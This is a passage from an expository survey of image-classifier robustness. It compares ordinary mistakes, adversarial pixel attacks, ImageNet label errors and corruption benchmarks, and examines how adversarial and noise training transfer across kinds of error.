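A curve with one large loop clearly crosses itself. If the loop is tiny, a slight change to the code removes it and changes the correct label. Kindermans and Staats therefore rate a curve as harder the less its code has to change before the true label changes. They ran PGD on the code with nine size limits, each double the one before, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest limit at which the label changed. They took the search directions from a different network, trained on a second set of curves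 called Taylor, which a program draws from polynomials. This makes the measure less likely to share the errors of the network they were studying. The search can miss a smaller change that would also change the label, so the recorded distances are upper bounds.

Of the misclassified test curves, 53% were within 0.01875 of the boundary, the smallest distance Kindermans and Staats measured, compared with about 6% of all test curves. Given the overall error rate of 1.25%, this implies that the network got about 11% of the curves in that narrow band wrong and about 0.6% of the rest. Ordinary mistakes are much more common near the boundary, although nearly half of them were farther away by this measure. Kindermans and Staats also found many of the missed crossings hard to spot, but they judged this by looking at examples and did not test people on the task.

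Some of the errors probably come from the low resolution of the images. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels, accuracy rose to 99.59%, eliminating about two thirds of the errors. A very small loop may not show up at the lower resolution.

### Attacks on the code and attacks on the pixels

When the attacker could only change the code, the most effective limit on the size of the change lowered accuracy from 98.75% to 94.8%. Larger changes lowered accuracy less, because they often altered the true label or turned the curve into an easier one. The curves on which these attacks worked were closer to the boundary than typical curves but farther from it than ordinary mistakes. One would expect this if an attack moves a correctly classified curve a short way into the hard region where the network already makes mistakes.

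The 94.8% figure may make the network look somewhat better than it is. It covers only one size limit, and an attacker who tried all nine limits on every curve would do at least as well. The search also did not require the true label to stay the same, and one that did might find more errors.

Attacks on the pixels were far more successful. A change of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The lengths of pixel changes and code changes aren't directly comparable, but no size of code change lowered accuracy nearly as much. The difficulty of the curve mattered little. The attacked curves lay at all distances from the true boundary, much like the test set as a whole, and many had an obvious crossing that the network no longer detected.

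The program could have drawn almost none of these altered pictures, so Kindermans and Staats conclude that the attacks work by leaving the data manifold. On this off-manifold account, the network learns in training how to label pictures that the program can draw, but its labels for pictures just outside that set are largely accidental.

A change of distribution alone caused few errors, however. A classifier can learn to tell SineNet curves from Taylor curves, yet the network trained on SineNet curves classified 98.72% of Taylor curves correctly, compared with 98.95% for a network trained on Taylor curves. The Taylor-trained network did worse on SineNet curves, at 97.59%, perhaps because SineNet curves are more varied. That drop is still tiny compared with the effect of the pixel attack.

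### What noise augmentation changes

If attacks succeed because the network was never trained on inputs just off the manifold, training it on such inputs should help. Kindermans and Staats retrained the network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 added to the pixels. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, so errors fell by about 92%. They compare this to inflating the manifold like a balloon around the clean pictures.

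Adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a picture with 3,600 pixels nearly always moves it about 4.8 from the clean one, so almost no noisy training picture is as close as the adversarial examples at 0.15. Training on pictures at that distance determines how the network behaves closer in only if its boundary is fairly smooth. The flat-boundary formula shows how this can work. At this noise level, an error at a distance of 0.15 corresponds to an error rate in noise of about 3%. If training brings the rate around a picture below 3% and the boundary there is roughly flat, no change of length 0.15 can cause an error. This explanation does not depend on the manifold, so the success of noise augmentation is weaker support for the off-manifold account than it first seems.

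The distances of the remaining adversarial errors from the true boundary now resembled those of ordinary mistakes, and the crossings were harder to see. The attack had covered much of the picture with a faint checkerboard when the network was trained without noise, but with noise training it was concentrated on the part of the curve that decides the label. This makes sense if noise augmentation has taught the network to ignore faint patterns elsewhere. An attacker then has to change the evidence for a crossing, and a small change can outweigh that evidence where it is slight.

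Kindermans and Staats split the new attacks into a part along the manifold and a part away from it, and found that most of the effect still came from the second part. The surviving adversarial errors therefore occur in similar places to ordinary mistakes, but the attacker does not reach them by drawing a slightly different curve.

Noise training gave weaker protection at 120 by 120 pixels. The network scored 96.50% against changes of length 0.15, but a picture with four times as many pixels allows a change twice as long for the same average change per pixel. At length 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% for the equivalent attack on the smaller pictures. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the length of the attack, so Kindermans and Staats expect to need ever more data to define the network's behaviour there. They also note that noise augmentation works less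 well on photographs than on their curves.

### Letters, digits and faces

Earlier experiments had separated the two sorts of attack, with less control over the boundary. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. For each adversarial example made by changing pixels, they searched for the nearest picture that their generator could produce. The nearest picture was almost always the original, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold.

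They also looked for on-manifold adversarial examples, which they define as altered pictures that the network gets wrong although the original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. For the fonts, they could search the generator's settings. For handwritten characters, small pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, they had to approximate the manifold by training a separate generator for each class. The changes they found were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an "8" or the collar of a pullover, although most of those for faces did not look realistic.

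They then varied only the number of training pictures, from 250 to 40,000. With more data, the networks made fewer ordinary mistakes and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but attacks on the pixels succeeded about as often as before. Success rates may not reveal an improvement when nearly every attack works, but on the photographs of faces the average size of the perturbation led to the same conclusion. This evidence suggests that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search, and that the usual adversarial examples have some other source.

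This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' finding that errors in noise predict how near the adversarial examples are. Pixel noise also takes a picture off the manifold, so their result connects two sorts of error that both occur off it. A network that makes very few mistakes on clean pictures can still make many in noise, and the error rate in noise is the one that matters for the attack.

Stutz and colleagues treated each class as a separate manifold, so there is no boundary between classes from which to measure distance. Kindermans and Staats object that this is unrealistic even for handwritten digits, where a 1 and a 7 can look the same. The Squiggles experiments add a measure of difficulty and show that most errors on the manifold are on hard pictures.

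### Whether these are one cause or two

One reading is that ordinary mistakes happen because the picture is close to the true boundary, while most adversarial errors happen because the attack moves the picture off the manifold. The two kinds of error can change separately. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, more training data reduced ordinary mistakes but did not make pixel attacks less successful. On the Squiggles, the higher resolution removed two thirds of the ordinary mistakes, but a network trained without noise became more vulnerable to pixel attacks.

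The other reading is that all these errors occur where training has not determined the answer precisely enough. Close to the boundary, the network needs many examples to get the label right, and off the manifold it normally has none. Once noise augmentation covers the surrounding space, difficulty is the main predictor of both sorts of error. Consistent with this reading, Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy and resistance to pixel attacks were clearly related in adversarially trained networks, whose training includes pictures off the manifold.

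The second reading, that both kinds of mistake come from too little training in the right place, is reasonable but explains less. It is testable only when someone specifies the place, and the experiments point to two places that need different remedies. Mistakes in networks trained in the usual way are therefore better described as having two causes. Training on noisy versions of known pictures would also do little for inputs from new classes, because a picture of an otter is very different from a slightly noisy picture of a dog. The Squiggles task has no inputs from new classes, so it can't show what causes mistakes on them.

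Some results also challenge the off-manifold account. The spheres show that adversarial examples can occur on the manifold, and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) concludes that such examples are powerful too and that adversarial training neglects them. On-manifold attacks on the Squiggles were weak, but that network had seen 66 million curves, which limits how far the result generalises. A network trained on less data makes more mistakes on the manifold for an attacker to find.

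Defences based on the account have done badly as well. Some used a generative model to move a suspicious picture back to the manifold before classifying it, and attackers got around them. Kindermans and Staats blame the quality of the learned manifolds, not the idea. Their explanation is hard to test on photographs, because lenses and compression methods leave different traces and nobody can say for certain which altered pictures are still natural. Kindermans and Staats also concede that some of their remaining adversarial errors are far from the boundary and may be due to non-robust features (predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse).

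### What the mistakes on ImageNet consist of

Squiggles have no wrong labels, and each picture has exactly one correct answer. Neither is true of ImageNet, whose standard test uses 50,000 photographs, each with one official label from a list of 1,000. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and found 5.83% for ImageNet.

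A fuller check gives a higher figure. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 photographs from scratch. About 12% of the official labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list. These numbers are uncertain too. The annotators were not experts on animal species, and they could see models' suggestions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that their labels and an earlier relabelling agree on only 86% of photographs about whether the official label is right.

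Wrong labels are more common among a network's apparent mistakes than in the test set as a whole. Using the new annotations, Guo found that 28% of the photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified had a wrong label. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 networks in his main group misclassified, the share was 61%. It is higher there because a correctly labelled photograph is excluded if even one network gets it right. Another 26% of the 1,892 had a correct label but showed several objects on the list, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the networks recognised. This is a preprint by one author, and language-model agents designed and ran the experiments under his direction, so the exact figures are tentative until they are replicated.

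In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined individual mistakes by ViT-3B, a network with three billion parameters that gives the official label for 89.5% of the photographs. They used a subset of 20,000 photographs for which earlier reviewers had already listed other valid labels. A panel of five reviewed all 676 answers that still counted as wrong. In 298 cases, the answer was correct or unclear, or the official label was wrong. The other 378 were real mistakes. They called a mistake major if it would be obviously wrong to a person who knows the class definitions, and minor if it was subtler.

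| Apparent errors examined | Wrong label or acceptable answer | Ambiguous picture or minor mistake | Plain model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B's 676 errors (Vasudevan and colleagues) | 44%, including unclear cases | 33% | 23% |
| One ResNet-50's errors (Guo) | 28% | Not separated | Not separated |
| Photographs that all 66 networks missed (Guo) | 61% | 26% | 11% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because many answers that matched a second valid label were removed before the ViT-3B review began. That removal alone can make a large difference. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, built a program to sort the errors of 962 models and found that missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors against the official labels. For ViT-3B, the program assigned 316 of the 378 real mistakes to a known type, such as confusing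 two similar classes, and left 62 as unexplained failures.

EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones, on the photographs that show something on the list. The new labels therefore don't show that networks are much better than their scores. They turned some of the model's mistakes into correct answers, but almost as many of its correct answers into mistakes. Where the official label was wrong, the model had often given the same wrong answer, presumably because the training labels contain similar errors.

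Vasudevan and colleagues directly tested how bad training labels affect accuracy. They found that 797 of the test photographs were also in the training set, each with a different label there. When they removed the copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on the 797 photographs rose from 26.9% to 40.2%. When any valid label counted as correct, accuracy rose only from 80.1% to 82.1%, so most of the disputed answers had already been acceptable.

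When a test label is wrong, a correct classification can be counted as a mistake, so these cases can't share a cause with adversarial examples. Any comparison of "misclassified" and adversarial ImageNet photographs includes many such cases. Wrong training labels can cause real mistakes, but adversarial examples don't require them, since attacks on the Squiggles network succeeded even though all the labels were correct. Kindermans and Staats therefore expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still be open to attack.

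The 378 real mistakes of ViT-3B only partly resemble those on the Squiggles. In 64.0% of them, the network confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, which for photographs is roughly equivalent to being close to the boundary. In another 14.3%, the picture showed something that belongs to none of the listed classes, and the network chose one that looks like it, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. This is the same failure as with new-class inputs, but within the ordinary test set. A further 7.9% involved unusual examples of their class.

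The panel classed the remaining 13.8% as spurious correlations, in which the network apparently relied on the surroundings. The network labelled one photograph of dishes a dishwasher, and eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. It labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors a shovel, and all ten of the most similar training pictures showed shovels standing upright outdoors. Neither photograph is a borderline case for a person, and the panel rated 40.7% of all the real mistakes as major. Ordinary mistakes on photographs are therefore less excusable than those on the curves, where Kindermans and Staats deliberately kept misleading correlations out of the data.

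## What training against one kind of error does to the others

Training the Squiggles network on noise also protected it against pixel attacks. Photographs allow a broader test because the corruption benchmarks contain many kinds of damage, so researchers can train against one kind and measure errors on the rest. These experiments don't include inputs from new classes.

### Gains and losses on the corruption benchmarks

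Ford and colleagues compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and with noise augmentation, in which σ varied randomly between 0 and 0.1. The second and third rows of this table average their figures for groups of corruptions. The researchers left Gaussian noise itself out of these averages.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise augmentation |
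|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Three noise corruptions | 58.5 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| The other twelve | 80.7 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Contrast, highest severity | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Adversarial training and noise augmentation each raised average accuracy across the corruptions by nearly five points. Both also made the network more resistant to PGD attacks, adversarial training more so. We would expect these results if the errors shared a cause, but almost all of the average gain came from the noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, accuracy rose by about one point with adversarial training and fell by about one point with noise augmentation.

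Noise augmentation improved accuracy on noisy images, but this is hardly transfer, because the test noise resembles the training noise. Adversarial training also raised accuracy on noisy images, by 19 points, and this is real transfer because the network was trained on changes found by a search, not on random noise. Both methods greatly improved accuracy on images with glass blur, although neither includes any blurring.

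Accuracy on fog and contrast fell instead. At the highest severity of contrast, it dropped from 85.7% to 55.3% with adversarial training and to 19.4% with noise augmentation. Stronger noise augmentation, with σ up to 0.4, reduced average accuracy over all corruptions to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues could test only noise augmentation, because nobody had released a robust network for that dataset. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under changed contrast. Much of the gain again came from noise, and without the two noise corruptions it shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.0. These figures cover 12 of the 15 corruptions, all added to the images in memory. In the heaviest fog, the noise-trained network trailed the ordinary one by 11.4 points on those images but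 by only 2.5 on the published compressed files, mainly because the ordinary network did worse on the compressed files.

Neither kind of training eliminates even the errors it targets. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. So even if all the kinds of error had one cause, some errors of every kind would remain after training. An increase in errors, as happened with foggy pictures, is harder to reconcile with a single cause.

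### A check on failed defences

Ford and colleagues also ran the test on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. Some compress the picture or reduce its number of colour levels, some try to remove the perturbation, and one resizes and pads the picture at random. The defences had seemed to work because they spoiled the gradients that PGD follows, so its search found no errors even though the errors were still there.

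None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, but training on noise did. The half-space formula predicts this, since a defence that really moved the boundary away would also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence measure its accuracy in noise, because this is much easier than proving that no adversarial example exists.

The check can mislead in both directions. The thresholding MNIST network would fail it, and a broken defence such as Adversarial Logit Pairing can still make predictions steadier. The result is also fairly weak evidence for a common cause, because a treatment that changes nothing important in the network will leave both kinds of error unchanged, whether or not they are related.

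### The frequency account

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain why noise and fog respond so differently to training. It treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. To filter a picture, the researchers compute the strength of every wave with a Fourier transform, set the waves outside a chosen range to zero, and turn the result back into a picture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones.

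Networks can classify images using either low or high frequencies alone. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures that a low-pass filter had reduced to blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. With a severe high-pass filter, which left patterns that people can barely see, accuracy reached 50%.

They then measured which frequencies each corruption affects. If $X$ is the clean picture, $C(X)$ the corrupted one and $H$ a high-pass filter, the share of the damage at high frequencies is

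$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph, which consists mostly of broad patterns. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect fine detail, while fog and changes in contrast mainly affect broad patterns.

This may explain the results of Ford and colleagues. Noise and PGD make fine detail unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend more on broad patterns. It then does better when fine detail is damaged and worse when fog or low contrast alters those patterns.

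To test this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total strength, restricted to a band of frequencies. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks. In the high-frequency bands, those two were far more accurate than the ordinary network.

A more direct test was to train a network with a low-pass filter in front of it, so that it never received fine detail. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 83.0%, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training and 82.9% for noise augmentation. It also had the same weaknesses, with accuracy falling from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under changed contrast. Removing fine detail is therefore enough to produce much of the pattern without training on noise or attacks. The match isn't exact, since the filter helped more with blur and less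 with noise.

Filtering out fine detail is not enough to stop an attacker. The changes PGD makes to pictures to fool the ordinary network contain more fine detail than photographs do, but Yin and colleagues found that this network was sensitive to waves of nearly every frequency. An attacker who cannot use fine detail can use other frequencies, so Yin and colleagues do not expect any defence based on filtering to work. JPEG compression, one of the failed defences, was partly an attempt to filter out fine detail. Against the adversarially trained network, the changes PGD found were mostly broad patterns.

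Adversarial training therefore seems to have at least two effects: it moves the boundary farther from the pictures and makes the network depend less on fine detail. The second effect alone could account for much of the benefit on corrupted pictures. If so, that benefit is partly a side effect of the training, which makes it weaker evidence that the network fails on corrupted and adversarial inputs for the same reason.

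### Where the frequency account fails

Training a network on low-frequency noise can make it less accurate in fog, even though fog is also mostly low-frequency, so frequency is not all that matters. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", whose waves had on average the same strengths as those of real fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves added one at a time, but it did worse in fog at every severity. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest.

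They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail and still classify well, but cannot ignore broad patterns, because these carry most of the information in photographs. Another possible reason is that fog noise copies only the strengths of the waves that make up real fog, not the way they line up. Real fog also hides parts of the object.

Varied augmentation can evidently reduce errors that noise augmentation makes more frequent, such as those in fog. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that its designers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the CIFAR-10-C benchmark tests those. AutoAugment still raised average accuracy on the benchmark to 86%, with gains on fog, contrast and every other corruption except pixelation.

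The frequency account explains the effects of training by one mechanism, but this doesn't show that the errors share one cause. A network that comes to rely less on fine patterns and more on broad ones makes fewer errors of some kinds and more of others. If all corrupted inputs failed for a single reason, training that weakened that reason would reduce some errors without increasing others. The results fit better with several weaknesses, some of which the same training happens to reduce. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, add that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so which errors increase and which decrease may differ between networks.

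Whether a treatment helps on average can also depend on how one computes the average. In the tests of Yin and colleagues, adversarial training raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81%, but it also raised the mean corruption error from 100 to 108. The mean corruption error averages the error ratios of Hendrycks and Dietterich, here with the ordinary network rather than AlexNet as the baseline, so the ordinary network scores 100 by definition. In these ratios, an increase in error counts for more where the ordinary network rarely fails. On brightened pictures, for instance, error rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of more than 2.5. Much of that rise is a general loss of accuracy, since the adversarially trained network classified only 87% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 96% for the ordinary network.

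### The strength of adversarial training

Ford and colleagues tested a network trained against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, the usual limit. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) varied this limit and found that whether adversarial training helped depended on it. With a smaller network than Ford and colleagues used, ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training gave 82.7% with a limit of 1 step, but 73.8% with the usual 8.

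They also trained against attacks that limit the total length of the change. A limit of 0.1 worked best for corruptions, giving 83.4%. The corruptions move a picture much farther than that, from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to about 13 for the strongest brightness change. Resistance to tiny worst-case changes can therefore carry over to much larger accidental ones, as the half-space formula suggests for noise.

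But as adversarial training gets stronger, resistance to attacks and robustness to corruptions stop rising together. When Kireev and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 0.1 to 1, accuracy on corrupted pictures fell from 83.4% to 73.7%, so the networks that best resist attacks are not the ones that best handle corruptions. They attribute the drop to the loss of general accuracy that comes with strong adversarial training.

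That explanation doesn't cover fog and contrast, where accuracy fell from the very smallest limit onwards:

| Limit on the length of the attack in training | Average, CIFAR-10-C (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Fog (%) | Contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.6 | 47.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

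At a limit of 0.1, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on clean pictures, but by 11 points on pictures with fog and nearly 13 on pictures with altered contrast. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the earlier results, because general accuracy hardly changed.

One simple shared mechanism could be that ordinary networks react too strongly to small changes of any kind. Very mild noise augmentation and very mild adversarial training both amount mathematically to penalising a loss that changes steeply with the input. Kireev and colleagues tried this penalty by itself. It raised accuracy on corrupted pictures to about 78%, but the gain was less than half of that from adversarial training, so the steepness of the loss at the clean picture explains only part of the effect.

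The effect of noise augmentation also depends on how strong the noise is and how many training pictures receive it. With a fixed σ, nearly every noisy picture is equally far from the clean one, and the network can specialise in that distance. Kireev and colleagues trained a network entirely on noise of σ = 0.05 and found that its loss was lowest near that level and higher both in stronger noise and on clean pictures. Adding noise to only half of each training batch, rather than all of it, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, with the best σ for each method. On ImageNet-100, which uses every tenth ImageNet class, accuracy on corrupted pictures was 47.5% with ordinary training, 46.7% with noise on every picture and 55.2% with noise on half of them. A poor result from one version of a training method may therefore reflect the details of that version more than the causes of the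 errors.

On ImageNet-100, adversarial training produced only a small gain, from 47.5% to 48.4%. Accuracy on one kind of shifted input, drawings and other renditions of known classes, stayed at 33.2%.

If two training methods weakened the same cause of error, adding the second to the first should help little. Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image edits, with a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's internal layers. On CIFAR-10-C, the variant gained 9.5 points by itself but only 1.9 on top of AugMix, perhaps because few errors were left to remove. On ImageNet-100, it gained 1.3 points by itself and 2.5 on top of AugMix. The two methods may therefore overlap on the small images of CIFAR-10-C, but there is no sign that they do on the larger images of ImageNet-100.

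### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

A network can also misclassify a shifted input because a familiar object appears against an unfamiliar background. The background is then a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training makes networks rely more on such cues.

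They start with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$ with weights $\theta$. An attacker may add any change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$. The worst squared error is then

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The attacker can thus add $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ to the error, so adversarial training tends to keep that term small. Suppose that a core feature and a spurious one both predict the answer perfectly in the training data. If the total length of the attacker's change is limited ($p=2$), the added error is proportional to the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 if the model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature, but about 0.71 if it puts ½ on each. Adversarial training therefore favors using the spurious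 feature as well, because the attacker then has to split the limited change between two features.

With a separate limit for every feature ($p=\infty$), the gain is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight does not help. It does help if the spurious feature varies over a larger range than the core one, because a smaller weight on it then has the same effect on the output. Real spurious cues predict less well than core ones, so training must balance accuracy against protection.

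Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each kind of limit, with ordinary ones. Adversarial training lowers accuracy in general, so they divided each network's accuracy on unusual pictures by its accuracy on ImageNet. For the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, this ratio was about the same for all the networks. For ObjectNet, which contains photographs workers took of household objects in their homes, the ratio was lower after adversarial training. ObjectNet varies rotation and viewpoint as well as background, so the lower ratio can't be attributed to background alone.

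ImageNet-9 includes pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from other pictures of the same class or from random pictures. When the background no longer matched the class, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy in relative terms, while a ResNet-50 trained against the largest attacks with a limit on total length lost 18.9%. The absolute loss was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained with a total-length limit, but in only five of the ten trained with a limit per colour value. This difference agrees with the linear theory, and the evidence that training with a per-colour-value limit does harm is weak.

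The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water. All the networks with a total-length limit, and 60% of the others, lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the bird and background did not match.

Spurious cues can even help a network resist attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 pictures from five of the classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the network was under attack, if the test pictures had the same tint. The difference in accuracy between the most and the least reliable tint was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. The example is artificial, as they acknowledge, but it shows that relying on spurious cues does not always make a network easier to attack.

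The constant ratio on ImageNet-C means that adversarial training on ImageNet brought no gain on corrupted pictures beyond what general accuracy would predict. Kireev and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet-100. Most of the evidence that adversarial training helps a lot with corruptions comes from CIFAR-10.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have not shown more than partial transfer between kinds of error. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) again describes adversarial training as harmful when the test distribution changes, but finds that adversarial perturbations can help under particular conditions. *AR2* (2025) treats resistance to attacks and to corruptions as separate problems with separate remedies. Its method makes a network attend to the same parts of a clean picture and its corrupted version.

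Some evidence suggests a narrower transfer. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes adversarial training meant to protect all classes equally. On CIFAR-10, this method also raised accuracy on the worst class by 0.9 points under Gaussian noise and 1.8 points under a colour change, compared with the best of three other adversarial methods. These differences are small, and the comparison did not include an ordinarily trained network, so the results are little evidence of how much adversarial training itself helps.

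*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looked for network features that stay steady when a picture is corrupted. Yang, Shi and colleagues doubt that findings about adversarial perturbations apply directly to corruptions such as fog, which alter the structure of the whole picture. In a ResNet-18, the share of steady features fell from the early layers to the deeper ones under both Gaussian noise and fog.

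Yang and colleagues also switched off either the steadier or the less steady half of the features in an early layer, then retrained a final linear layer on clean pictures. Across 15 corruptions, networks that kept the steadier half lost less accuracy when the pictures were corrupted. But the features were scored separately for each corruption, so those that are steady in noise may not be the ones that are steady in fog. The experiment shows the same kind of weakness in each case, but it doesn't show that the same features are responsible.

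Their training method favours steady features. It lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, but also reduced clean accuracy by about one point. On a second set of corruptions, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, the error fell less, from 79.4 to 78.2. They also added the method to four networks that already used other augmentation or regularisation. All four improved on ImageNet-C, by 2.6 to 4.7 points, but three got slightly worse on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$. Even among corrupted inputs, training that reduces one group of errors can leave another unchanged or slightly increase it.

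## Which errors fall with larger models and broader data

Training experiments compare a network before and after one treatment. Another test compares hundreds of trained networks that differ in size, design and training data. If two kinds of error share a cause, networks that make fewer errors of one kind should also make fewer of the other. But better networks tend to make fewer errors of every kind, whatever the causes, so the comparison must control for overall accuracy.

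### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. The networks included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some treatment meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The researchers distinguish natural shifts, which consist of unmodified pictures from a new source, from synthetic shifts, which consist of altered versions of existing pictures. Corruptions and adversarial examples both count as synthetic.

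They illustrate the problem of general accuracy with two models. Model A classifies 80% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 75% of shifted ones. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B does slightly better on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points to the shift and A loses only 5. To compare such models, Taori and colleagues fit a curve β to the ordinary networks, which gives the accuracy to expect on shifted pictures from a network's clean accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a network achieves beyond that:

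$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose ordinary networks with 80% clean accuracy usually score 68% on the shifted pictures, and those with 90% usually score 79%. Then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −3. A treatment can raise effective robustness while lowering a network's accuracy on both clean and shifted pictures, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the treatment changes accuracy on shifted pictures.

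ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, collected by repeating the original procedure. An ordinary network's clean accuracy predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Most treatments did not raise a network's accuracy above this prediction. Extra data sometimes did, but only slightly. EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million additional images, was predicted to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2 and lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

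Effective robustness to synthetic shifts hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for PGD attacks. The correlations may be low partly because ImageNetV2 is a mild shift. The networks differ little on it after accounting for clean accuracy, and a narrow range of values lowers any correlation. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts.

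One exception was a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, which resembles an attacker's search among small changes. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. For ResNet-50 networks, however, relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, meaning that adversarial training lowered their accuracy on these videos. Another exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, on which one adversarially trained network with a modified architecture gained 5.7 points in accuracy. Kireev and colleagues found no such gain on ImageNet-100.

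### Accuracy on the line

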